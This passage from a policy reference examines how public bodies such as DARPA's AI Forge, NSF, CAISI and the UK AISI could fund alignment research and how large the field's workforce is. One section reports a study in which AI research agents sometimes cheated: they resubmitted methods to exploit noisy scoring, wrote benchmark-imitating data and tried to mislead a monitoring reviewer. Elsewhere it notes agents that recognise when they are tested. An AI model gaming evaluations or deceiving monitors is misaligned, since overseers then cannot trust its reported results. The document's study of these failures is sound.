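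GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, followed in 2019. It dealt with attackers who alter a model's input, for example by putting a patterned sticker on an object so that a camera system misidentifies it. The researchers released Armory, a public tool for testing defenses against such attacks. In 2024, DARPA requested proposals for AI Quantified, a program to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will fail.

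In February 2026 DARPA launched CLARA, a program that aims to build machine learning and automated reasoning into a single system (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Automated reasoning draws conclusions in explicit logical steps that a person can check. DARPA's officials think the usual approach, which attaches a reasoning tool to a large language model, gives only weak assurance. If CLARA succeeds, engineers will have a safer alternative for some tasks, but developers will still need to find out why today's language models misbehave.

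In each of these programs, researchers can specify what the machine should do, such as keep an aircraft on the taxiway or recognize an object. They then try to make it do so under difficult conditions or despite an adversary. A general-purpose model has no such specification for most of what it does. It could withstand every sticker designed to fool its image recognition and still learn to tamper with the tests a programmer uses to judge its code. DARPA's earlier programs therefore left it with managers and contractors who know how to test AI but have less experience with models whose goals are in doubt.

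### AI Forge

DARPA's newest program in this area, AI Forge, covers much more of alignment. It began with one sentence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. DARPA and NSF developed the program together, and CAISI helped shape the research agenda. The program's guide for researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), lists 15 research challenges, five in each of the three subjects.

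The guide defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is wider than the usual meaning of control and close to a definition of alignment. One challenge concerns models that learn the wrong goal, either because the training reward failed to capture what people wanted or because a goal that worked in training fails in a new situation. Another is to develop secure enclosures for AI agents whose goals may have diverged from their operators'. A third is to develop evaluations that still work when an agent has learned to recognize when it is being tested.

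By a generous count, nine of AI Forge's 15 challenges would fit in a call for alignment research: all five on interpretability and four of the five on control. The other six mostly concern attackers or the record of where a system's parts came from. Only three of the 14 known projects in the NSF program dealt with general-purpose models. But applicants to AI Forge choose their own challenge, so the mix of funded projects could be very different from the mix of challenges.

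Individual projects, which DARPA calls Project Ventures, last up to a year. In its information request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first competition capped awards at $1.5 million, including overhead, according to *About AI Forge*, a site run by GovSignals, which operates the program's online platform. Teams get cloud computing in addition to the award, so a university team could run experiments that would otherwise take most of its grant.

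A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the competition. It publishes the call and collects abstracts of up to five pages. A Governing Council picks the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates subcontracts with them. Neither NSF's grants office nor CAISI's small staff has to process the awards, so Congress could add money to AI Forge without first enlarging either.

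### Thirteen months to the end of the first competition

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan calls for the program |
| January 2026 | Eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies discuss the challenges at a workshop |
| 1 June 2026 | DARPA publishes the 15 challenges and asks universities to describe their capabilities |
| 22 June 2026 | Universities' responses are due |
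| By 27 August 2026 | The first competition has closed |
| 23 October 2026 | The organizers' chosen date for publishing the next schedule |

Almost a year passed between the Action Plan and the publication of the challenges, which is slow for an agency known for speed. In late August, after the first competition had closed, GovSignals listed no active projects. Some time before 23 October, the program's front page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, showed a new set of challenges but no winners. Riverside Research may have signed subcontracts without announcing them, so the lack of listed winners is only weak evidence of delay.

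Some of that time was needed because three agencies, eight companies and more than a dozen military and intelligence offices had to agree on the challenges, and the organizers had to build a forum to run the competition. A DARPA manager working alone could have skipped most of this. Later rounds should also be faster, because the organizers expect a new call about every six months and unsuccessful universities can revise their ideas and try again. Over time this would give DARPA a stock of proposals to draw on if its budget suddenly rose.

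The second phase was much quicker. The organizers opened and closed a competition within about nine weeks of receiving the universities' responses. DARPA had also asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract within 30 days of selection and what usually delayed signing, which few funders check before choosing winners.

### Who can apply

DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the information request, and GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions in August. The list includes Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, and many universities with no reputation in AI safety. The number of responses shows only that universities are interested in DARPA's money, though DARPA takes it as proof of urgent nationwide demand.

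Each university may submit only one abstract per competition, on one challenge. This keeps the reading manageable but would become a serious obstacle if the budget grew. Spending $100 million in a year on projects of $1.5 million would take about 67 awards. Two competitions with 129 universities could produce at most 258 abstracts, so the council would have to fund at least a quarter of them. A university with four strong alignment groups could submit an abstract from only one of them each time. DARPA could remove this limit by adding a sentence to the next call.

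Only US universities and military academies may lead a project. Nonprofit alignment groups and companies may take part only as partners, and only if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories can't take part. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and give at least a fifth of their time to the project. Researchers who are neither may join the team, but DARPA must approve every foreign participant, including permanent residents, before the team presents its idea.

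These checks could slow or discourage work in a field that relies on foreign students and postdocs. The Pentagon already struggles with similar checks. A watchdog criticized the Pentagon for understaffing its vetting of professors' foreign ties, and the department turned to AI for help (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

### Military purposes and open results

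Congress funds DARPA to serve national security, and DARPA's director reports to the Pentagon's under secretary for research. A nominee for a senior Pentagon post promised the Senate Armed Services Committee to keep the agency "focused on missions that most align with a rapidly changing world". If war or a new weapon changed those missions, DARPA could drop an alignment program.

Defense priorities already affect AI Forge. Eleven of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists are defense or intelligence bodies; the others are NSF and CAISI. Several of the challenges call for safeguards that don't reduce a system's performance on its mission. One, on systems that keep learning in the field, is based on the premise that the military benefits outweigh the risks, though an alignment researcher might have wanted to study whether that's true.

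Much of the research would be useful anyway, since a method for finding a hidden aim in a military model should work on a commercial one too. Members of the alignment community shared the program manager's letter on the forum LessWrong. Their post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, describes the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. That matters if armed forces are going to use these models whether or not anyone makes them safer.

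AI Forge is more open than many people might expect of a DARPA program. Projects must qualify as fundamental research, which universities can normally publish, and the organizers want teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. But DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, and a classified program would be far less useful to outside developers. Congress could make open publication a condition of the funding.

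AI companies may have more influence than the generals. The companies helped choose the challenges, and DARPA said it might share universities' responses with company representatives acting as advisers. The companies know better than anyone how their models fail, and the program depends on access to those models. But universities may hesitate to embarrass them, just as they may hesitate to embarrass the companies that donate to AISI's fund.

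### Setting an exam for alignment

An alignment program manager would have to invent a measure of progress, whereas NASA could count the asteroids it found. DARPA's method depends on having such a measure, because without a test partway through a project, a manager has no agreed reason to stop it if it is failing.

A program manager could have a separate team prepare 20 models, half of them with a planted hidden aim, and ask each research team to say which models have one. A team that guesses by tossing a coin will get 10 right on average, and 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The manager could therefore stop any project that scored below 15 after 18 months. The test is demanding and fair, and DARPA would probably run it well.

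Testing a tool on planted aims might still mislead. People who plant an aim choose one they can describe, and they use training methods they understand. An aim that arises by accident in ordinary training may be vaguer or leave different traces in the model, so a tool could find every planted aim and still miss an accidental one.

Exams for training methods are harder to set. If a team claims that its method cuts cheating from 20% of tasks to 2%, the model may cheat less in general, or it may have learned to recognize when it is being checked. The guide to AI Forge acknowledges that capable agents can game tests in this way. A manager under pressure to show progress within four years would be tempted to accept the 2% figure.

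DARPA's method still suits the parts of alignment research where someone other than the researchers knows the right answer, such as finding aims planted in a model or containing an agent that a rival team has told to escape. It works less well for open questions, such as why a model acquires one goal in training and not another, because researchers need to be able to change direction when a result surprises them. NSF's looser grants give them more room to do so.

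### After the manager leaves

DARPA's programs last three to five years on average. When one ends, DARPA moves the money to other priorities, and the manager and support team usually leave for other jobs and may not be available even to answer questions. The short term creates urgency, but somebody else has to maintain the tools and keep the best teams together afterward. For a weapon, a branch of the armed forces often does this. No public agency is responsible for doing it for alignment, though AI companies would presumably adopt any method that saved them trouble.

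AI Forge's one-year projects make the problem worse. A professor can't responsibly promise a new doctoral student four or five years of support based on a 12-month award, so most of the money will go to people who already have the skills. The steps GovSignals lists end with a demonstration to the Governing Council and don't include a follow-on grant. NSF is already a partner and could offer longer grants to the teams that do best. It would need to set aside the money before the first projects finished, or their postdocs would have left by the time the new grants arrived.

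## Are there enough researchers and good proposals?

CAISI, AISI, NSF and DARPA would all have to draw on the same small field. Thousands of people want to enter it, and many can run an experiment that someone else has designed. Far fewer, perhaps a few hundred, can pick a question worth studying and supervise a team. An agency that made 200 awards of $500,000 would need one of these people to lead each.

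### How many people work on alignment?

About 620 people were doing full-time technical AI safety research in September 2025, according to a public list from that month, roughly twice the estimate for 2022. The list's compiler used an AI search tool to look for organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each did this work. Technical safety is broader than alignment, since it includes defenses against users who try to get around a model's safeguards. If the field kept growing at the list's rate of 21% a year, it had about 750 people by the autumn of 2026.

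| Where they work | People on the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits, startups and people working alone | about 350 |
| University groups | about 130 |
| AI companies | about 90 |
| Government bodies (AISI and ARIA) | about 50 |

The figure for companies depends most on who is included. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate six months after the 2025 list, in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 15. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many in six months, so Olson probably counted kinds of safety work that the list leaves out. Using her figure would raise the total to about 900.

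The list also misses many Chinese groups, and university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that his center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list. But the list also counts the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The field looks much larger when measured by papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted by a group of academic conferences. The number on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most such papers have several authors, so a few thousand people may have worked on at least one that year, though many of them will have spent most of their time on something else.

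None of these totals separates students from group leaders, but training programs give a rough idea of each. About 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish an AI safety research fellowship in 2026, more than three times the number on the 2025 list, though some of the programs are short or remote. The best guide to how many people can supervise research is probably MATS, a nonprofit that trains newcomers. It planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in its summer 2026 program, its largest so far. Some of the mentors work on policy, and others have jobs at AI companies or AISI and could not easily lead a project on a public grant. Independent researchers, who often live on small grants, hardly appear in any count, and the 2025 list includes only two.

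### Getting into the field

Researchers traditionally train by doing a doctorate, which takes about five years in the United States. Good figures on the number of doctoral students in alignment are hard to find. If 100 of the 130 people in the listed university groups were students in five-year programs, about 20 would finish each year.

Fellowships are much quicker. MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks and pays for living costs and computing. It accepted a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022, when it first took open applications. By the summer of 2026, it was making offers to fewer than 6%, as MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows.

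| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS put 63 people on a waiting list even though a mentor had ranked them. They are better evidence of how many good applicants missed out than the low acceptance rate, because many of the 2,203 applicants may have been unsuitable. With those 63, the program could have been half as large again. MATS offers each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, so at those rates the 63 would have cost about $2.7 million, plus housing and staff. That is small compared with a $100 million fund,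 and mentors' time was probably harder to find than the money.

Other programs are just as selective. One fellowship's organizers estimate in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that they accept about 3.5% of applicants, and they think rates below 5% are very common. Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, has about 25 fellows per cohort. More than 200 people have taken part in a four-month fellowship at Anthropic since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

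Fellows can usually extend their stay. Pivotal recently accepted about 90% of requests for an extension of up to six months. At MATS, about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension get one, normally for six months, and they can then apply for another six. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that about 10% have helped found an organization or research team. These are good results, although a program that accepts one applicant in twenty will have chosen some people who would have entered the field anyway.

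### The shortage of people who can lead

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the kinds of people they needed. Technical organizations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few newcomers before the quality of supervision drops, so many organizations hire only people who need little help. They also rely heavily on references from researchers they know, which makes it hard for an outsider to get a first job.

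The interviewees found "research taste" especially hard to teach. They meant the ability to spot a promising question, plan a project of the right size and change priorities without constant guidance. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. A program officer reading a newcomer's first grant proposal would have even less evidence to judge by.

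MATS describes these interviews as impressions, not a quantitative study. Still, MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior ones. But it accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for its winter 2026 program, so evidently many more people are willing to supervise than MATS uses. Either it considered most of the others not good enough or it didn't have room for them, and a public agency could usefully find out which. A few larger organizations also told MATS that they had been kept from growing by internal limits on staff numbers, not a lack of supervisors.

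First grants do little to ease the shortage of group leaders, because those from AISI and AI Forge are too short for a new leader to take on doctoral students. An agency could create more group leaders by paying for five-year posts, but the results would come too late for a legislature that wanted research within three years.

### What private funders receive

AISI's alignment competition attracted more than 800 applications for 60 awards, and AISI published unusually full figures on it. The large philanthropic funders say less about the proposals they turn down. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably provides more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

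Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants for private funders, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of them say they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the time to assess them. A public agency might therefore find some sound proposals already waiting. However, grantmakers have an interest in describing their work as understaffed, and nobody has published a list of the opportunities they missed.

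If these grantmakers distribute $300 million a year, each handles $5 million to $10 million. This fits the earlier estimate that CAISI or NSF would need about ten program managers for a $100 million fund. But ten people would be a sixth to a third of everyone who now does this job, and hiring them from the foundations would leave even more proposals to those foundations unread. An agency would do better to recruit some of its managers from research groups or from the foundations' rejected job applicants.

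### Pay, computing and unreleased models

AI companies hire many of the people a public program would want to fund. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time. They still do safety research, but they can no longer lead a university project. Goolsbee's findings on scientists' wages suggest that if an agency tried to outbid the companies, much of the money would go to higher pay.

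Computing is a simpler problem because money can solve most of it. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, and MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month. Anthropic's rate would come to $180,000 over a year, nearly as much as NSF's entire average research grant of $192,400 a year. A grant program with ordinary university budgets would therefore be unable to fund many of the experiments that fellows now do in their first months in the field.

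Access to models is harder to buy. Outside researchers can train and examine models that developers have released for download, and they can pay to query commercial ones, but they usually can't see how a company's newest model changes during training. Teams that build safety measures into commercial products also have to avoid making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and the people MATS interviewed said this work can't be studied outside the companies. An agency could ask for access on its grantees' behalf, as AI Forge is trying to do, but the companies would decide what to show.

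### Can people switch from other fields?

One reason for optimism is that alignment can recruit from larger, related fields. Anthropic's fellowship requires neither a doctorate nor earlier work in machine learning, and fellows with backgrounds in physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well there. Some of AISI's awards went to economists and physicists. But these people were the best of many applicants, and Anthropic's fellows choose from project ideas their mentors have already come up with.

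Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, tested the idea in a less likely place, consulting firms that do machine-learning work for other companies. They found 403 such firms with about 3.27 million employees and used keywords and language models to assess résumés on LinkedIn. Their middle estimate was that 1,121 of the employees were highly capable machine-learning researchers (80% confidence interval: 252 to 3,165).

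That would be more people than the whole 2025 list of safety researchers, but the estimate depends heavily on how Schons and colleagues corrected for false matches. In a test, the best method wrongly accepted about 7% of unsuitable résumés, which would mean over 240,000 false matches among 3.27 million people. The same procedure also found only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which is far too low.

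Their second experiment is more convincing. In the summer of 2025, eight firms spent three days adding a method to existing research software. The method was meant to make a model forget selected information in stages. Three firms scored above 90%, and two others did well enough for a conditional recommendation. The researchers had approached 97 firms and received only 20 applications, so these eight were unusually willing and capable. The firms charged up to $350 an hour, though two did the trial for free.

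Even the best firms wanted a senior outside alignment researcher to define the goal and direct the work. So people from neighboring fields can become useful within weeks if someone tells them what to build. Learning to choose which questions to research takes longer, and no study here shows how long. Hiring consultants could let an agency's good research leaders run larger projects, but it wouldn't give the agency more leaders.

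### Can computing replace researchers?

In the same trial, agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30 to 40%, well below the pass mark. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They also see far more exciting research directions than there are researchers to test them. Agents could be a great help to a team with that shortage.

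In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) ran a broader test of whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known problems in AI models. Anthropic's blog carries the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
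|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it internally treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
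| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, as the researcher. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents could read each other's results and improve on them.

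Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. For every benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, so improving one benchmark while neglecting the others raised an agent's score little. Agents couldn't train on the benchmarks' own data or copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

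The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked on.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. In up to eight hours, they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

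The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Humans submitted each idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. If human and agent scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 methods would land about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four human ideas about 1.0. Some of the agents' lead therefore comes from making many attempts, and some from luck in noisy scoring. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and preserved the model's abilities. A researcher working normally would have noticed this and tried again.

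Anthropic's chart for deception also makes the gap between the agents and humans look wider than it was. It compares the agents' 85% with 20% for humans, which is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic reports in the text that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

The agents' low cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost around $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200. For work of this kind, an agency could buy more research by paying for computing.

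Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to a company's own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found training data that brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet had optimized for the same type of automated audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Few people outside Anthropic could have done this experiment, because it needed an unreleased model.

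### What agents can't yet judge

Every part of the study relied on people having already worked out which failures to look for and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and checked the benchmarks before the agents started. They warn that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, and that one that appears only after days of independent work would be slow to test. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

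The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they produced, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and could read the agents' reasoning, but a model that cheated more deliberately might disguise its reasoning.

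*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if the agents were not trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research has no clear right answer, and people often can't tell whether it has been done well. Agents could produce a convincing argument that a new model is safe, and if neither people nor other agents noticed a serious error in it, the developer would go ahead with false confidence. Searching a model for hidden aims that nobody planted has this problem, because there is no known answer to check the results against.

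For now, then, automation is most useful for the work that is already easiest to staff. The people MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years and demand for research judgment to rise. They find that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written bad code, while beginners often accept it. An agency could let grant holders spend part of their awards on AI agents instead of assistants, and one good leader might then run several projects. But beginners have usually learned to lead by doing the work that AI agents would take over, so the agency would also need to pay some of them to keep doing it.

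## How do the four bodies compare with NASA's office, and how much could they spend?

NASA's asteroid program was tiny in fiscal year 2009, but it already had several things that an alignment fund would have to create. The table compares it with the four AI bodies in late 2026.

| | NASA's asteroid program, 2009 | CAISI | AISI | NSF | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate for the research | A 2005 law that set a target | Testing and standards, on the Commerce Department's orders | Ministers decide | All of science, under a 1950 law | Research for national security |
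| Annual money for it | $4 million | No fixed sum; $10 million for all its work | No fixed sum; about $80 million for all its work | No fixed sum; $8.75 billion for all its work | No fixed sum; $4.3 billion for all its work |
| Managers who can make awards | One | None known | Research sponsors, with a board that decides | Hundreds, but few known to specialize in alignment | Nearly 100 in 2016, few known to specialize in alignment |
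| Existing grant program | Yes, with fewer than 20 projects | None | Alignment Project, closed to applicants | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, ended after two rounds | AI Forge, running |
| Agreed measure of progress | Share of large asteroids found | None | Milestones for each project | None beyond each project's own aims | Tests for each program |
| Working research groups | Survey telescopes in use | None funded | 60 teams | At least 14 teams, mostly in robotics | No AI Forge winners listed by late October |

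NASA had a legal target for years before it had the money to pursue it, whereas an alignment fund would probably have money before it had a target. NSF and DARPA have billions of dollars and broad powers, but no law sets which alignment problem any of the four bodies must solve or by when. Officials would have to decide both while the deadline for committing the money approached.

The NASA Office of Inspector General notes that the program also received $1.9 million in 2009 from a different research budget. If that money counts, the program's funding grew about sevenfold by 2014, not tenfold.

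The existing telescopes probably helped most, because NASA could pay the teams running them to do more. In 2014 NASA was paying three survey teams with five telescopes, and those teams had reported about 73% of all the observations of near-Earth objects in the Minor Planet Center's records. Alignment has nothing quite like this. Some of its strongest groups work inside AI companies, which don't need grants. AISI's 60 teams come closest, since AISI already knows them and could extend the best projects, but it recommended that projects last no more than two years, so some of the teams may soon break up.

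An alignment fund would also have no measure of progress as simple as a count of asteroids. A manager of 20 projects might have to judge a mathematical proof, an experiment on cheating and a new way of reading a model's internal computations, and couldn't rank them by a single number. Each project would take more of a manager's attention than a telescope did at NASA's office.

### Three limits

None of the four bodies has published an estimate of how much alignment research it could fund well. The following calculation is this reference's own, and it is rough. It takes the amount a body can award well as the smallest of three sums:

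- Legal limit: the amount that the body's legal powers allow it to award.
- Management limit: managers × awards each can oversee × average award.
- Proposal limit: fundable proposals × average award.

If a legislature voted $500 million, that would equal 50 years of CAISI's appropriation or about six years of AISI's budget. It would be a much smaller increase for DARPA and NSF. It is about 12% of DARPA's budget, and it would add about 6% to the $8.8 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes for NSF.

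In the first round of its safety program, NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million, about $1 million each. At that size, $500 million would pay for about 500 awards. NASA's program executive had 64 awards in fiscal year 2013, so eight managers with his workload could handle 500. But the auditors found that workload too heavy. If each manager had 20 awards, the fund would need 25 managers.

The figure of 20 is a judgment, but NASA's history gives it some support. The program executive had fewer than 20 projects in the years before the budget rose. He later told the auditors that the program needed at least four to six full-time positions, which works out to 11 to 16 awards per person in 2013. At that ratio, 500 awards would need 32 to 47 people, though he was presumably counting support staff as well as managers.

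Finding 25 managers would be harder than paying them. At IFP's rate for CAISI staff, they would cost $8.75 million a year, less than 2% of the fund.

Good proposals seem even scarcer. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals in its alignment competition, and its average grant was about £450,000. If all 101 deserved funding, they would have cost about £45 million ($61 million at $1.34 to the pound), which is 12% of $500 million.

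AISI received just over 800 applications. Funding all of them at the same average, including those its researchers thought irrelevant or impossible, would have cost about $480 million. So a legislature that wanted to spend $500 million on grants like AISI's would need roughly 800 good proposals, about as many as AISI received in total.

### How far to trust these numbers

The awards in the worked example last several years, so the number of managers needed depends on whether the $500 million comes once or every year. NSF's $10.9 million covered three or four years of research, so an average project cost around $300,000 a year. If the $500 million came only once, 25 managers could follow the 500 projects to the end. If it came every year and each project lasted three years, 1,500 projects would be running by the third year, and the agency would need 75 managers.

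An American agency could not count on getting the money every year, either. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported that Congress's budget talks were deadlocked on 20 November and that the chance of a government shutdown was growing. If an agency had promised researchers three years of support but received the money one year at a time, a dispute like this could leave the researchers unpaid.

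The figure of $1 million per award also leaves out some of the paperwork, because one project can need several awards. Six of the 11 projects NSF announced involve more than one university, and the 11 projects are divided into 18 university shares in total. Arizona State, for example, has its own award for its part of a joint project. If NSF made a separate award for every share, the average award was about $600,000, and 500 projects would require about 820 awards. Twenty-five managers would then have about 33 awards each, although one progress meeting could cover several of them.

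The British average of £450,000 assumes that the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the whole £27 million to the 60 projects. It first described £27 million as the total funding available, and its program page later listed over £27 million awarded to over 60 projects (AI Security Institute). Neither statement makes clear whether the total includes the up to £5 million in computing credits that Amazon Web Services offered. If it does, the average cash grant was closer to £370,000, and the 101 shortlisted proposals would have cost about $50 million.

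A bigger problem is that a proposal on a shortlist may not be fundable. AISI turned down 41 of the 101, and outsiders can't tell how many were weak and how many simply ranked too low. The length of a shortlist also depends on how many full proposals a funder is willing to read.

Shortlists can vary widely in how selective they are. In an earlier grant program for systemic safety, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, of which it funded 20 with up to £200,000 each. About 27% of applicants reached that shortlist, compared with about 13% in the alignment competition, but only one in four finalists won funding, compared with three in five. If AISI had used the looser cutoff for alignment, the same applications would have produced more than 200 finalists and a proposal limit of about $130 million, though they would have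 contained no more good ideas. The funded projects give a safer minimum, since AISI judged 60 good enough, at a cost of about $36 million.

Some of the errors make the estimate too low. AISI opened its call with only £15 million, and a fund 25 times as large would attract people and whole university departments that never considered applying. AISI also capped most grants at £1 million and gave researchers six weeks to write a first proposal. A team that wanted £3 million for a four-year study would have had little reason to apply. A second call would bring back some of the 41 losing finalists with better proposals.

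But each project needs a leader, and perhaps only a few hundred people can lead one. In the first year or two, a larger call would probably raise the number of applications much faster than the number of sound ones. Three hundred fundable proposals therefore seems a generous guess for a large call held soon.

Funders could spend much more on computing without funding more projects. If each member of 101 three-person teams received as much computing as Anthropic's fellows do, about $180,000 a year, for two years, it would cost $109 million and raise the proposal limit from $61 million to $170 million. This may be the easiest way to spend a large sum usefully, because some questions require large experiments. However, a team working on a mathematical theory may need very little computing.

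Large research centers would also raise the average award. Ten centers at $50 million each would use the entire $500 million, and two managers could keep track of them. But counting each center as one proposal is misleading, because each would need perhaps ten senior researchers. Ten centers would therefore need 100, drawn from the same few hundred people. The centers' directors would have to find good leaders instead of the agency, and they might do it better than a program manager but would not have more candidates.

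### Which limit comes first at each body?

Award size affects how much money a body can use, but not whether it runs short of managers or proposals first, because the average award is a factor in both limits. Very large awards are an exception because each takes more of a manager's time. Which runs short first depends mainly on how many suitable managers and fundable proposals there are.

The next table varies both. It assumes awards of $600,000, about the same as AISI's, and compares 101 fundable proposals with 300. It also compares the managers each body might assign at once with a team of ten. Each managers-at-once figure is a guess:

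- CAISI could spare two people from its testing work.
- NSF could assign four program officers, as it did for its earlier safety program.
- AISI could use seven researchers, roughly the number it would have needed to help all the shortlisted applicants.
- DARPA could appoint three program managers.

Each manager oversees 20 awards, except at DARPA, where each oversees 40 because managers have support teams and an outside organization handles AI Forge's paperwork. The word in brackets shows what runs out first.

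| Body | Managers at once, 101 proposals | Managers at once, 300 proposals | Ten managers, 101 proposals | Ten managers, 300 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $24 million (managers) | $24 million (managers) | $61 million (proposals) | $120 million (managers) |
| AISI | $61 million (proposals) | $84 million (managers) | $61 million (proposals) | $120 million (managers) |
| NSF | $48 million (managers) | $48 million (managers) | $61 million (proposals) | $120 million (managers) |
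| DARPA | $61 million (proposals) | $72 million (managers) | $61 million (proposals) | $180 million (proposals) |

These amounts are for a single round of awards and assume that the law allows the spending. The law may not currently allow it for CAISI, because the center can't move money into a new grant program without Congress's approval, so its legal limit is close to zero until Congress acts. An appropriation that named the fund would solve this, but CAISI's place in government might still change. The bill that would write the center into law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered putting it under the Department of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer.

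Even two managers may be an optimistic assumption for CAISI. IFP thinks a center with $26 million a year, well over twice CAISI's present appropriation, would still lack the staff to collaborate with DARPA. CAISI would gain more from hiring than any other body. With ten managers, it could award two and a half times as much even if the number of good proposals stayed at 101.

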